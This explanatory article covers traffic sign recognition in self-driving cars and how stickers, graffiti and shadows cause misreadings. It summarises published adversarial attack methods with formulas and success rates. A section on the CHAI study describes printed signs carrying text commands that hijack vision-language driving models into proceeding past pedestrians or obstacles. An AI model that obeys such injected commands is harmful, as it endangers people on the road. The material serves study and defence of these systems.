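# Graffiti, stickers and shadows on road signs: how robust self-driving cars are, and who certifies it before deployment

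## How does a self-driving car read a road sign?

Traffic sign recognition (TSR) finds road signs in a car's camera images and works out what they mean. It is now common. Wang, Xie and colleagues checked the websites and manuals of the 15 best-selling car brands in the United States for *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), and found that at least 13 use a windscreen camera for TSR. In its simplest use, TSR shows the current speed limit on the dashboard. In a driverless taxi, it contributes to the decision to stop at a junction.

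A self-driving car recognises road signs with a neural network. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers until its answers match the labels on a large set of example pictures, so nobody has to write rules such as "a red octagon means stop". This works well on clean signs. Real signs also carry artefacts, meaning anything on or over a sign that is not part of its design, such as paint, a sticker, dirt or the shadow of a tree. Engineers cannot tell how the network will respond to artefacts just by looking inside it. How far a car can rely on its sign readings, and who ought to check that before it reaches the road, depend largely on how the car gets from a camera image to a decision to brake.

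### From image to label

A stop sign at a junction passes through roughly six steps. Some newer cars run a single end-to-end model from camera image to steering and braking, but the conventional arrangement looks like this:

| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Light from the road ahead | A stream of images |
| Detection | One image | A box around each thing that looks like a sign |
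| Classification | The part of the image inside a box | A sign type, with a confidence between 0 and 1 |
| Tracking | Boxes and labels from successive images | One sign with one settled label |
| Map comparison | The label, the car's position and a stored map | A sign that the map confirms or contradicts |
| Driving decision | The sign, its position, the car's speed and route | A warning, a new set speed or a stop |

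*Beyond Benchmarks* (Mishra, Tailor and Lone, 2026) describes a system that covers the camera, detection, classification and tracking steps and ran on a 399-dollar computer in a moving car for 55 minutes. Its detector examines every third image and returns only the corners of a box around each candidate sign, without classifying it. The main difficulty at this stage is that distant signs look small. A sign 200 m away can occupy as little as 10 by 10 pixels, according to *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* (Lazar, Sridhar and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm, 2026). The Qualcomm team therefore adds lidar, a laser scanner that measures distance. Signs have a retroreflective coating that reflects laser light straight back to the scanner, so they stand out in the lidar data even at night or against glare. Lidar helps much less with reading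 a sign than with finding it, because the team's pipeline still judges the sign's face mostly from the image.

In the system of Mishra and colleagues, a classifier then receives the contents of the box plus a margin and assigns a probability to each of 41 sign types. The type with the highest probability becomes the label. The probabilities have to add up to one, so a stop sign under heavy graffiti, which may not closely resemble anything on the list, will still be labelled as one of the sign types unless the designers have provided an "unknown" label, as these did. A list of 41 is also short. Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving*, arrived at 454 categories when they merged sign collections from around the world.

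A car at 50 km/h covers the last 100 m before the junction in about seven seconds, and a camera that records 30 images a second takes about 200 pictures of the stop sign in that time. Tracking links the boxes from one picture to the next, so that the software treats them as a single object. The system by Mishra and colleagues then chooses the sign's label by vote. It keeps the last five labels for each tracked sign and locks a label that has enough votes and a high enough average confidence. Another label can replace it only by winning the vote with an average confidence that is higher by a set margin. On their test videos, this raised the share of sign instances with the correct label from 64.75% to 75.33%. But when they added the same tracking, voting and filtering rules to a rival model, its accuracy fell from 72.90% to 66.98%.

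Voting removes errors that come and go, such as those from motion blur or oncoming headlights. But paint and stickers stay on the sign, and if one produces the same wrong label in every picture, the vote is unanimous and the wrong label locks. Mishra and colleagues point out that a system which always gives the same wrong answer would score 100% for consistency. A tree's shadow is probably somewhere in between, since it may stay put during one approach and be gone an hour later.

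Published accuracy figures therefore need some care. The same team tested three existing TSR models on still images from videos filmed at night on Indian roads, and on the raw videos themselves. The models' scores, which combine finding a sign with labelling it correctly, were 20 to 30 percentage points lower on the videos; the model that did best on stills fell from 94.46% to 65.73%. Part of the gap arose because the people who compiled the stills had discarded frames with severe glare or blur, which a car on the road has to handle.

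Lazar and colleagues report a far better result, a miss ratio of 0.49% over 221,068 driving sequences. This ratio counts only signs that the system failed to detect, so a stop sign that it detected but misread would not raise it. But on a harder set of scenes, with frequent occlusion and rapid changes of viewpoint, their detector and tracker together found 74% of signs.

Their pipeline also adds notes to each sign before passing it to the planner, the software that chooses the car's path and speed. It estimates how much of the sign is out of view, in steps of 25%. It records whether the sign applies to the car's own road, and treats any sign more than 100 m away as irrelevant for the moment (a car at 108 km/h covers that distance in a little over three seconds). It also marks the sign's face as readable or unreadable, so that the planner can ignore unreadable signs, including those that are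 severely weathered or partially occluded. Ignoring a blurred plate on a side road is sensible, but ignoring a stop sign covered in paint has the same effect as not detecting it, unless the car has some other record of the sign.

### What the map adds

That other record is usually a map. Before its cars begin operating in a new area, Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, maps the area in detail, including its stop signs, kerbs and crosswalks. The cars then match this map with live sensor data. A sticker on a stop sign doesn't change the map, which is a strong argument for using a map.

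Maps go out of date, however. Waymo (2020) describes cars that come across closures or construction zones missing from the map, where the live sensors have to correct it. Waymo (2023) mentions handheld signs and roadworks without the proper signs. In such places, the car has little else to rely on if it misreads what is in front of it.

When the camera and the map disagree, the car follows a priority set in advance. Auto.cz's *Jak funguje čtení značek v autě*, a Czech article on how cars read signs, quotes Hana Stolařová, who heads the development of this function at the supplier Valeo, as saying that the carmaker chooses whether the system should trust the map or the camera more. The article also reports that a new Fiat and a new Audi ignored the signs on a Czech motorway with a limit of 150 km/h, because their data did not yet allow for a limit above the earlier legal maximum of 130. A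 car that trusts the map more will ignore graffiti but get new limits wrong, while a car that trusts the camera more will tend to read new limits correctly but be misled by graffiti.

The map and the camera are not always independent either. In an on-road case study, Zhao and colleagues used recognised signs to add entries to a map. A map made this way can inherit the camera's mistakes, so later agreement between the two is weaker evidence of a correct reading than it seems.

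### Warning, set speed or stop

The harm a misread sign can do depends on whether a human or the system is driving. Driver assistance helps with steering, speed or warnings while a human remains responsible for driving. An automated driving system (ADS) performs the whole driving task within stated conditions, without a supervising driver. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard, sets out the usual scale, which runs from Level 0 to Level 5 and classes systems at Level 3 and above as ADS. The scale excludes systems that only warn the driver, because they do none of the driving.

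The automation level applies to the feature in use at a given moment, so one car can operate at several levels. Product names are a poor guide to the level. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), for example, is driver assistance because the driver must stay attentive and ready to intervene (Digital Trends, *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, 2026).

A misread speed limit sign matters least when the car only uses it to warn the driver. The car displays the wrong limit or beeps at a driver who isn't speeding, and the driver can ignore it. According to Auto.cz, a misread limit also affects adaptive cruise control if the driver has it switched on, so the error can change the car's speed.

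Reading the sign matters most when a car has to stop at a junction. *Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control*, a page of Tesla's Model S manual, describes how a driver-assistance feature handles this. When the cameras detect a stop sign, a message appears on the display, the car slows, and a red line on the display marks where it will stop. The driver then presses the accelerator to continue. If no red line appears, the car neither slows nor stops, and the driver has to brake. Tesla warns that even its latest maps lack some stop signs, so the feature relies heavily on the cameras, and that the car may not respond to a junction hidden behind a tree.

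With an ADS, there is no driver to notice the missing red line. The system may be able to get help from a remote human, but this safeguard can fail. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that had its stop arms out and queried a remote agent about whether the bus's signals were active. The agent answered no, and the car drove past the bus, according to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026). A remote agent could make a similar mistake about a defaced sign.

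An ADS has to manage all this only within its operational design domain (ODD), meaning the roads, weather, light and other conditions it was designed for, and it should not drive outside them. Companies can change the ODD. Dallas Observer's *Waymo suspends robotaxi operation in Dallas following scrutiny over software, safety* (2026) reports that Waymo tightened its weather limits after one of its cars drove into a flooded road in San Antonio, and later suspended service in Dallas and five other cities. Floods can be forecast, but a sticker can appear overnight on any street, and trees cast shadows in fine weather, so it is hard to see how a company could exclude stickers and shadows from its ODD and still offer a useful service.

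### Three groups of artefacts and three kinds of error

Artefacts on road signs fall into three groups by cause. The first is natural: shadow, foliage, dirt and fading. Kia's *Limitations of Intelligent Speed Limit Assist* warns of dirty signs and of signs partly obscured by "surrounding objects or shadows", and Volvo Cars' *Limitations of Road Sign Information* lists faded, damaged and snow-covered signs.

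The second group is vandalism by people who are not trying to fool a machine. A BMW manual, reproduced in ManualsLib's *Signal for exceeding speed limit* (2023), lists signs concealed by "objects, stickers, or paint" among the system's limits. None of these manuals indicates how often this happens.

The third group is adversarial perturbations, which are changes to an object or image that someone searched for because they make a model make a mistake. Wang and colleagues explain that in the physical world, these are usually a printed patch on a real sign or a poster of a whole sign.

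The camera receives the same kind of pixels in all three cases, whatever the intent, but searching for a change that fools the classifier makes an error more likely. *Traffic Sign Classifiers Under Physical World Realistic Sticker Occlusions* (Bayzidi, Smajic and colleagues, 2022) tested 11 neural networks on images of German signs with ordinary-looking stickers added. Up to five stickers in random positions, covering as much as 20% of the sign, barely lowered average accuracy, whereas stickers in positions chosen to cause errors lowered it far more. This is fairly reassuring about casual vandalism, but the random result is an average over 100 repeats. The researchers found the most damaging positions by trying random ones and keeping the worst, so a vandal could hit on one by chance.

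Whatever its origin, an artefact can lead to three kinds of error:

- **A missed sign.** The system does not register a sign that is there. With a stop sign, the car may enter the junction without slowing. Researchers call a deliberate attempt to bring this about a hiding attack. It is harder against cars with spatial memorisation, which keep a sign in memory from its first detection until they have passed it.
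- **A wrong sign.** The system finds the sign and gives it the wrong type, which can happen easily because many types share colours and shapes, as *Traffic Sign Recognition for Autonomous Driving Using Branched YOLOv2 and Geometric Features* (2026) observes. A misread speed limit can then become the set speed. No artefact is even necessary: when Sweden redrew the running children on one of its warning signs, Auto.cz reports, a camera took the new version for roadworks.
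- **An invented sign.** The system registers a sign where none applies, and a car may brake for no reason that the driver behind can see. The deliberate version is an appearing attack. The accidental version happened during Auto.cz's test drive in Prague, when the system took a "100" sticker on a bus for the speed limit in the middle of the city. Stolařová could not explain it on the spot, and on a second drive the error did not recur.

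### Who vouches for the car

Before a car with any of these functions can be sold in the European Union, a public authority must approve its design. This is called type approval, and many other countries recognise approvals based on common United Nations rules (European Commission, 2025).

A new UN regulation, not yet in force, would require the maker of an automated driving system (ADS) to provide a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk in its stated use. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* describes the regulation as built around the safety case. UN News (2026) reports that the ADS must also drive at least as well as a competent human.

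The United States relies on self-certification, in which the maker declares that a vehicle meets federal standards, though the regulator can step in later. In November 2026, the regulator opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether an earlier software fix had failed to stop them from passing school buses with flashing red lights, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

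## Why can stickers or graffiti change what the car reads?

A classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers. Many of the sign classifiers in this research shrink every picture to 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which makes 3,072 numbers. The classifier uses these numbers to compute a score for each sign type.

Every possible picture is then a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. Training divides that space into regions, such as one for "stop" and one for "speed limit 45". The decision boundary between two regions is where their scores are equal. Training examples determine where the boundary runs between ordinary photographs, but they have little effect on it elsewhere, and most of the space consists of pictures no camera has taken. A photograph of a stop sign can therefore be far from every photograph of a speed limit sign but close to the boundary in some unusual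 direction, and an adversarial perturbation is a change that moves the picture in that direction.

Some simplified arithmetic shows why the direction of each change matters. Suppose that raising any one of the 3,072 numbers by one step on the 0 to 255 scale raises or lowers the lead of "stop" over "speed limit 45" by 0.001, depending on which number it is. Someone who knows the direction for each number can shrink the lead by about 6 by moving them all two steps the harmful way. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the lead by only about 0.1. The figures would differ in a real network, where the effect of one pixel depends on the others, but this is the basic reason a pattern found by searching can do more damage than an accidental one of the same size.

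### The search, written as a formula

An attacker can find the harmful direction by reusing the method that trained the network, but adjusting the picture instead of the network. This requires full access to the network, which researchers call a white-box setting.

The historical starting point for road signs is the work of Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*. For a single picture, their search looks like this, in slightly simplified notation:

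> minimise over δ:  λ‖δ‖ₚ + J( f(x + δ), t )

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| x | The original picture, as a list of numbers |
| δ | The perturbation, meaning the amount added to each number |
| f | The trained classifier, which stays fixed |
| t | The wrong label the attacker wants, such as "speed limit 45" |
| J | The loss, which is large when the classifier's answer is far from t and small when it is close |
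| ‖δ‖ₚ | The size of the perturbation; p sets how to measure it (p = 1 adds up the absolute changes, p = 2 gives the straight-line distance) |
| λ | A weight that sets how much a large perturbation counts against the attacker |

The computer calculates how a tiny change to each element of δ would alter the total, adjusts δ slightly to lower the total, and repeats this many times. A higher λ makes the search favor changes that people are less likely to notice. An attacker who will accept any wrong label can instead push the answer away from the right one.

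### Surviving distance, angle and light

A perturbation for one picture rarely survives on a road, where the car never takes exactly that picture. As the camera approaches, the sign grows, tilts and changes brightness, and each of these changes moves the picture to a different point in the space. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, dealt with this by putting the changes into the search itself. They named the method Expectation Over Transformation. "Expectation" is the mathematical word for an average:

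> maximise over x′:  average over g of [ log P( t | g(x′) ) − λ · d( g(x′), g(x) ) ]

Here x′ is the altered picture and g is a random transformation, such as a rotation combined with a rescaling and a change of brightness. P is the probability that the classifier assigns to the wrong label t after the transformation, and d is the visible difference between the altered and original pictures after g is applied to both. At each step, the computer draws a few new transformations and changes x′ in the direction that most improves the average result across them. A pattern that works only from straight ahead in sunshine scores badly, so the search moves toward patterns that work across the whole range of transformations.

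In a test on 1,000 flat images, each put through 1,000 random transformations, the method made a general image classifier give the attacker's chosen label 96.4% of the time on average. The researchers also printed a plastic turtle with a surface pattern found by the method and photographed it 100 times from various viewpoints. The classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 photographs, something else wrong in 16 and a turtle in 2. The method worked less well on a baseball, which got the chosen label in 59 photographs.

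Athalye and colleagues found that a perturbation generally has to be larger to work under a wider range of conditions. A pattern that has to work on a road sign throughout a car's approach, and in different weather, therefore usually has to be visible to passers-by.

### The stop sign of 2017

Eykholt and colleagues solved the visibility problem by making the pattern look like something people ignore. They confined it to patches shaped like graffiti or stickers, on the reasoning that drivers are used to both. Their full objective adds this restriction and two other practical matters to the single-picture version:

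> minimise over δ:  λ‖M·δ‖ₚ + NPS + average over i of J( f( xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ) ), t )

M is the mask, a grid of ones and zeros the same size as the picture. Multiplying δ by M removes every change outside the permitted patches. NPS, the non-printability score, penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce. The pictures xᵢ are many views of the same sign. Some are real photographs taken from different distances and angles and in different light, and others are computer-made variations. Tᵢ turns and scales the patches to fit each view. The average serves the same purpose as in Expectation Over Transformation, although Athalye's team used only computed transformations.

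The position of the mask affected the result, so the team ran the search twice. They first searched the whole sign, using a penalty that favours a few concentrated changes, to find where the classifier was most sensitive. They then searched only within a mask over those areas.

They then tested the printed results in two stages. In the laboratory, they photographed the sign from fixed positions 5 to 40 feet (1.5 to 12 m) away, at angles of up to 60 degrees. In the drive-by stage, they fixed a smartphone to a car, started recording about 250 feet (76 m) from the sign and drove towards it on a straight track at up to 20 mph, then classified every tenth video frame. They counted a success only if the classifier read the clean sign correctly under matching conditions and gave the attacker's chosen label for the altered one. This rule matters for any later test, because without it, errors that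 the classifier would have made anyway could count as successes.

| Alteration of a stop sign | Classifier | Laboratory positions | Drive-by frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-size printed poster | LISA-CNN | 100% | 100% |
| Graffiti-like lettering | LISA-CNN | 66.67% | Not reported |
| Abstract black and white stickers | LISA-CNN | 100% | 84.8% |
| Abstract black and white stickers | GTSRB-CNN | 80% | 87.5% |

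These attack success rates, the share of trials in which the perturbation causes the intended error, became famous, but they come from a small experiment. The laboratory figures are based on 15 combinations of distance and angle, so 66.67% is 10 out of 15. The drive-by figures are shares of frames from a few recordings, not of whole drives. Still, if 84.8% of frames have the same wrong label, tracking software that chooses the most common label across frames would choose the wrong one, so the result was more than a momentary glitch.

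The classifiers, which the team built themselves, were a more serious limitation. LISA-CNN, named after a US sign collection, had three convolutional layers (layers that scan a picture for local patterns), distinguished 17 sign types and was only 91% accurate on ordinary test images. GTSRB-CNN used a German collection and was 95.7% accurate. The researchers also cropped each image by hand before classification, which a car cannot rely on. When they used roughly random crops instead, the sticker attack produced the chosen label in about 70% of cases on LISA-CNN and 60% on GTSRB-CNN, and a wrong label of any kind in 90% and 100%.

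### Why a detector is harder to fool

A car's detector first has to find the sign in a view of the whole street, and attacks on detectors lagged behind for some years. The 2019 survey *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* cited several works that concluded the altered road signs were no danger to detectors at the time, but noted that other methods could fool them.

*Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) gives several reasons for the difference. The sign's position and apparent size change constantly in video, printing distorts the pattern, and an attacker normally has no access to the network inside a car. The detector's structure also makes attacks harder. The study used YOLO v5, a popular detector that examines an image in a single pass. For a 640 by 640 pixel image, it produces 25,200 candidate boxes, each with a probability that it contains an object and a probability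 for every sign type. To hide a sign, an attacker has to lower the object probability in every box that covers the sign well enough to count. To turn one sign into another, the attacker has to keep the object probability high while lowering the probability of the right label and raising that of the wrong one.

The researchers adapted the search accordingly. They pasted the altered sign into many different street scenes at varying sizes, and added blur and loss of resolution to the usual random transformations, to imitate a camera in a moving car. They then discarded the thousands of boxes that had nothing to do with the sign, and wrote a separate loss for each of four goals. Finally they had the signs made to the normal specifications for material and size, and filmed them from a car at 20 to 30 km/h over the last 30 m. They also filmed the signs for four other detectors, which the search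 had never used:

| Goal | Successful frames from the moving car, YOLO v5 | Range of success on the four other detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the sign | 96.48% of 824 | 71.02–97.64% |
| Cause any wrong label | 90.48% of 525 | 47.80–100% |
| Cause one chosen wrong label | 92.87% of 645 | 0–58.62% |
| Invent a sign | 60.48% of 630 | 11.94–54.73% |

Detectors are harder to fool, but a better search for attacks can do it. Attacks that hide a sign transfer best to detectors they weren't designed for, probably because they only have to destroy the evidence for a sign. Making a detector report one particular wrong sign depends much more on the details of the network under attack. Hiding and mislabelling signs also worked on the speed-limit display of a 2021 production car.

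The results depended heavily on lighting and mounting height. At night, headlights reflecting off the sign washed out the printed pattern, and the attack that aimed at a chosen label almost failed within 10 m. When the team raised the sign from 1.5 m to 5.5 m, the success rate for a chosen label fell by 45 percentage points within 10 m but rose from 54% to 96% at 20 to 25 m. The same sign could therefore look harmless or dangerous depending on the height and light in which it was tested.

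The rates also count each frame separately. The hiding attack failed in about 29 of its 824 frames, and a car that remembers the signs it detects (spatial memorisation) may need only a few of those frames to register the sign. The test covered only the last 30 m, and a car may have detected the sign well before then.

### Stronger classifiers and thinner patches

For years, researchers kept testing new attacks on LISA-CNN and GTSRB-CNN, which made it hard to tell whether the attacks were strong or the classifiers weak. Pavlitska, Müller and Zöllner (2024), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines*, addressed this by training eight network designs on both the US and the German sign collections. Three came from the sign literature, including the two from 2017, and five were general-purpose image classifiers. All scored at least 96% on clean images.

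In digital tests, the general-purpose networks were much less vulnerable, and two of them, MobileNetv2 and ShuffleNetV2, resisted both a subtle and a conspicuous version of the attack. LISA-CNN was the easiest to fool. Size does not explain these differences, since GTSRB-CNN has more parameters than any of the other seven networks.

For a physical test, the team pinned printed stop signs to a white wall and moved a camera towards them, using only the three established designs. The LISA-CNN design, trained on US signs, gave the attacker's label in 100% of trials with both the subtle and the conspicuous version. The same design trained on the larger German collection gave it in 1.71% of trials with the subtle version and 39.14% with the conspicuous one. Another design never gave the attacker's label when trained on US signs, but when trained on German signs it did so in every trial with the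 conspicuous version. The 2017 success rates therefore do not apply to sign recognition in general. A score of 0% does not prove safety either, because this measure counts only the label the attacker wanted, and a network that misread the stop sign as something else would also score 0%.

Attacks have improved as well. In *The Outline of Deception*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025) confined the pattern to a thin band around the sign's edge, leaving the sign's number or symbol untouched. They also designed the pattern to limit differences in colour and texture between the band and the rest of the sign. The band covered less than 10% of the picture on average, yet in digital tests it caused errors in 80% to 92% of images, depending on the classifier. On printed signs, patterns made for the GTSRB-CNN classifier fooled it in 78.3% of photographs and three other classifiers in 43.3% to 51.7%.

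A driver can therefore read a sign easily while a network misreads it, so an inspector cannot judge the risk by checking whether the symbol is visible. It is less clear how far this result applies to a car. The researchers printed the signs on A4 paper, photographed them with a phone from 0.5 to 1.5 m away, and cropped the photographs before classification. If a print filled the width of the sheet, the furthest view corresponds to seeing a full-size stop sign from about 5.5 m, where a car should have almost stopped. The attack also succeeded less often at greater distances, and the researchers did not test it on a detector.

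### Ordinary stickers and real graffiti

All the patterns so far came from a computer search over colours and shapes. Someone who puts a band sticker on a stop sign has done no such search. In an intermediate case, the sticker is ordinary and only its position comes from a search.

A sticker's position alone can be enough to cause a misreading. *Adversarial Sticker* (2021) tested this on a sign detector with a Chinese collection, and the detector's score on a standard 0-to-1 scale fell from 0.82 to 0.23 in digital tests. *Adversarial Universal Stickers* (2025) used a single plain black or white rectangle and tried many combinations of size and position. It fooled the classifier on all three signs in the test, but the classifier was LISA-CNN again, and some of the rectangles were up to half as wide and half as high as the sign.

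The most informative comparison comes from Bayzidi and colleagues, who took their realistic stickers outdoors as well and filmed the signs from a car over the last 50 m. Their table of results, given here as the percentage of correct answers averaged over two or three networks, also includes a retest of the 2017 method:

| Sign | Clean | 2017 method | Realistic stickers in searched positions |
|---|---|---|---|
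| 30 km/h limit | 97.85 | 29.22 | 0.71 |
| Yield | 100 | 67.12 | 2.59 |
| Stop | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| No entry | 99.64 | 71.95 | 5.15 |
| Children crossing | 100 | 1.13 | 0.70 |

Neither method could change how the network read the stop sign, the sign that made this research famous. Bayzidi and colleagues explain this by its design. No other sign in the German collection has eight sides or carries the word "stop", so the network has several independent clues. Many other signs share a shape and border and differ only in a small central feature, so a sticker over that feature hides the only evidence that distinguishes them. The team concluded that covering the important features matters more than printing an eye-catching adversarial pattern, and that the 2017 method succeeded in their tests mainly because it covered those features.

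This makes the distinction between an attack and vandalism less clear. Covering the distinguishing part of a sign with a sticker requires no mathematics, and it may confuse human drivers too. However, the team's reassuring result for randomly placed stickers comes only from edited images. The outdoor tests covered sticker positions found by search and two published attacks, but no randomly placed stickers. The researchers also did not try fluorescent or other unusual materials.

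Heavy damage to a sign can be a problem even when nobody has searched for a pattern that fools the network. *Training A Neural Network For Partially Occluded Road Sign Identification* (2025) reports that a detector trained on 11,000 images of fully visible signs did badly once more than 50% to 60% of a sign was covered. The researchers also tried training with artificial squares and stripes over the signs, and concluded that a network needs to train on real images of covered signs to cope with them.

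Such images are scarce, especially images of graffiti. *Rethinking Infrastructure Inspection as Image Difference Classification* (2026) used inspection records from National Highways, the body that runs England's main roads. Only 20 of its 970 image pairs are labelled as showing a vandalised sign face, fewer than for any other defect. That is far too few to support a safety claim, because even a system that read all 20 signs correctly could still have a true error rate on vandalised signs as high as about one in seven, at the usual 95% confidence level.

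Researchers supplement the limited supply of real images of damaged signs with artificial ones. *A VLM-Enhanced Framework for Comprehensive Traffic Sign Condition Assessment* (2026) uses 317 images of damaged signs from a public collection, 89 that its team collected and 300 made by adding effects, including graffiti, to other images. Riya, Hoque and colleagues (2023) also altered images from a public collection to study the effect on recognition. *Synset Signset Germany* (2025) contains computer-generated signs with dirt, scratches and the worn stickers that its makers found to be common in real data, but the generator was trained to reproduce wear from little more than 200 real signs.

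An attack on a sign classifier can also imitate natural damage. *Adversarial Wear and Tear* (2025) describes a search restricted to changes that resemble natural ageing. By a standard measure of similarity between sets of images, the resulting images were closer to photographs of real damaged signs than were those from an attack that only shifts colours. This suggests that some plausible-looking damage would fool a classifier, but it doesn't show how often weather or vandals cause such damage.

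A regulator would first ask how often a current system misreads signs with real graffiti, broken down by sign type and by how much of the sign face the paint covers, but this figure is hard to find. A survey of how many signs on a given road network have graffiti would be just as useful. Without both, the evidence supports only a rough ranking of the risks. A few randomly placed stickers seem to be a small risk on average, stickers over a distinguishing feature are a large one, and nobody can yet say where typical graffiti falls between them.

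### When the words are the attack

So far we have discussed networks that pick a label from a fixed list. Such a network cannot follow instructions, so at worst it mistakes a board with an instruction to drive on for some real sign. A vision-language model takes images and text together and can read and reason about words in a scene, so it can treat those words as instructions to act on.

*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) studied this weakness systematically. The name is short for "command hijacking against embodied AI", meaning AI that controls a machine such as a car or a drone. The attacker can show a printed sign to the camera and send test questions to the model, but cannot inspect its internal workings. The attacker also knows the developer's standing instructions to the model, which is a fairly generous assumption.

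The search has two stages. In the first, a second language model generates short commands. The researchers place each one in a set of images and feed the results back to that language model to get better commands, which produces a small dictionary of promising phrases. In the second stage, a program tries random combinations of phrase and colours, keeps the most successful, and then tries similar ones. It looks for a single sign that works across many images of a scene. The logic is the same as in Expectation Over Transformation, but this method needs only the target model's outputs.

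The driving test used DriveLM, a research system that takes six camera images, asks a vision-language model a chain of questions about the scene and then outputs an action such as braking or turning. In one scenario, the car is stopped at a crossing while pedestrians walk in front of it. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the model, the system output the attacker's chosen action in 81.8% of image trials with the sign and 6.2% without a sign. The rate with the sign was almost the same, 81.9%, on images that the search had not used.

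For InternVL, a smaller open model, the corresponding rate on new images was 51.3%, but the model gave the same dangerous answer in 33.1% of trials with no sign, so much of its apparent vulnerability is ordinary unreliability. Burbano and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's larger response to its better text recognition. If they are right, improving a model's reading could make this problem worse, whereas one would expect it to help with misread speed limits.

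A sign's wording and appearance both affected how often the attack succeeded. In trials where the attacker wanted the car to proceed, phrases found by search succeeded 66.2% of the time with GPT-4o when shown in plain colours, and 84.2% when the search also covered colour. Example signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also worked, so people nearby may not understand the instructions meant for the car.

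The team then printed the signs and tested them with a small robotic vehicle whose path was blocked by a second vehicle. The correct command was to stop. GPT-4o gave the command to proceed in 87.8% of photographs with the sign on the obstacle and 92.5% with the sign to one side, compared with 4.3% without a sign. Even when its written reasoning mentioned the danger of a collision, it could still treat the sign as permission to move. The trials without an attack used no sign at all. A sign with irrelevant words would have been a better control, because it would have separated the effect of the command from the effect of an unfamiliar object in view.

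The conditions in these experiments differed greatly from those of a car on the road. Both models were general-purpose products with no special training for driving, and the researchers left the effect of such training, including training on attacked images, to future work. GPT-4o is also well behind the models of late 2026. In the robot trial, the model's answer was the driving command, whereas a conventional self-driving car detects obstacles with separate software that does not take instructions from signs. The 81.8% figure therefore applies to one research design under attack and cannot be used to estimate how often a deployed car would obey a hostile sign. The more a vision-language model influences when a car moves, the more relevant the figure is to that car.

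Making the model ignore all text would remove this weakness, but the car would then miss written instructions it needs, such as signs held up by road workers and temporary notices that can override the map and permanent signs. Burbano and colleagues argue that checking who issued an instruction is also impractical on a public street, because a car cannot know in advance everyone who may legitimately direct it. They conclude that the system has to judge whether an instruction suits the situation, for example by refusing to drive towards people on a crossing, whatever is written on a sign.

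## Can the shadow of a tree do the same?

A shadow changes the picture of a sign without anyone touching the sign. Several research groups have made sign classifiers fail with nothing more than a patch of shade, so in the laboratory the answer is yes. But those groups searched for the shape and position of the shade, whereas a tree's shadow falls wherever the sun and the branches happen to put it. How often real trees cast a harmful shadow on a sign is a separate question, and there is much less evidence on it. (Shadows on the road surface, which can make a car brake for nothing, are a different problem.)

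### A triangle of reduced lightness

The usual way of modelling a shadow comes from Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Shadows can be Dangerous*. They draw a polygon over the picture of the sign and darken whatever part of the sign lies inside it. To do this, they convert the picture to a colour format called LAB, which stores lightness (L) separately from two colour values (A and B), and multiply the lightness inside the polygon by a number k:

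> inside the shadow: L′ = k · L  
> outside the shadow: L′ = L  
> A and B stay the same everywhere

The researchers checked this against 400 photographs from a public collection of shadow images. On average, lightness inside the shadows was 0.43 times the lightness outside, while the two colour values were 0.99 and 0.90 times their values outside. Treating shade as only a loss of lightness is therefore a fair approximation.

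In most of the tests, the polygon was a triangle, defined by the six coordinates of its three corners. This makes the search far smaller than one for a sticker, in which every pixel can have its own colour. The search also works in a black-box setting, meaning that it requires no access to the network's internals, only the classifier's confidence scores for the pictures submitted to it.

The method is particle swarm optimisation. The computer starts with a set of random triangles and measures the classifier's confidence in the correct label under each one. It then moves every triangle partly towards its own best position so far and partly towards the best position found by any triangle. This continues until the label changes or the computer reaches a limit on the number of rounds. If it reaches the limit, it can start again with new triangles, for up to five runs in all.

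Zhong and colleagues attacked LISA-CNN and GTSRB-CNN, the two designs from the 2017 sticker experiments, in versions that were at least 99% accurate on clean images. At the average darkness of k = 0.43, they found a triangle that caused an error for 98.23% of the US test images and 90.47% of the German ones. Fainter shadows succeeded less often:

| Lightness left in the shadow (k) | LISA-CNN | GTSRB-CNN |
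|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 100% | 97.37% |
| 0.43 | 98.23% | 90.47% |
| 0.55 | 93.18% | 84.25% |
| 0.70 | 72.71% | 66.73% |

All of these figures come from digital tests, in which a computer darkened stored pictures using a separate triangle for each one. The team had also removed the darkest pictures from both collections, including some of signs already in shade, so the percentages describe well-lit signs.

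### Tests with real light

For the physical tests, the team added Expectation Over Transformation to the search, using ten copies of the picture with different blur, brightness, angle and depth of shade. A second search then made the resulting wrong label more stable.

Outdoors, the researchers used a piece of cardboard to cast the shadow on a US 25 mph speed limit sign in sunlight, and filmed the sign as the camera moved towards it. The classifier misread the sign in all 220 frames and gave the same wrong answer, 35 mph, in 95.91% of them, so software that uses the most common answer across frames would also have output 35 mph.

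This result comes from one video of one sign. The researchers drew the box around the sign by hand in every frame, so the test did not show whether a detector would find the sign or how well it would crop it. They repeated the experiment on four speed limit signs in a dark stairwell, with a flashlight in place of the sun, and the classifier misread 95% to 100% of the frames. Every physical test used speed limit signs, which differ from one another only in their digits. None used a stop sign, which Bayzidi and colleagues could not disguise with stickers.

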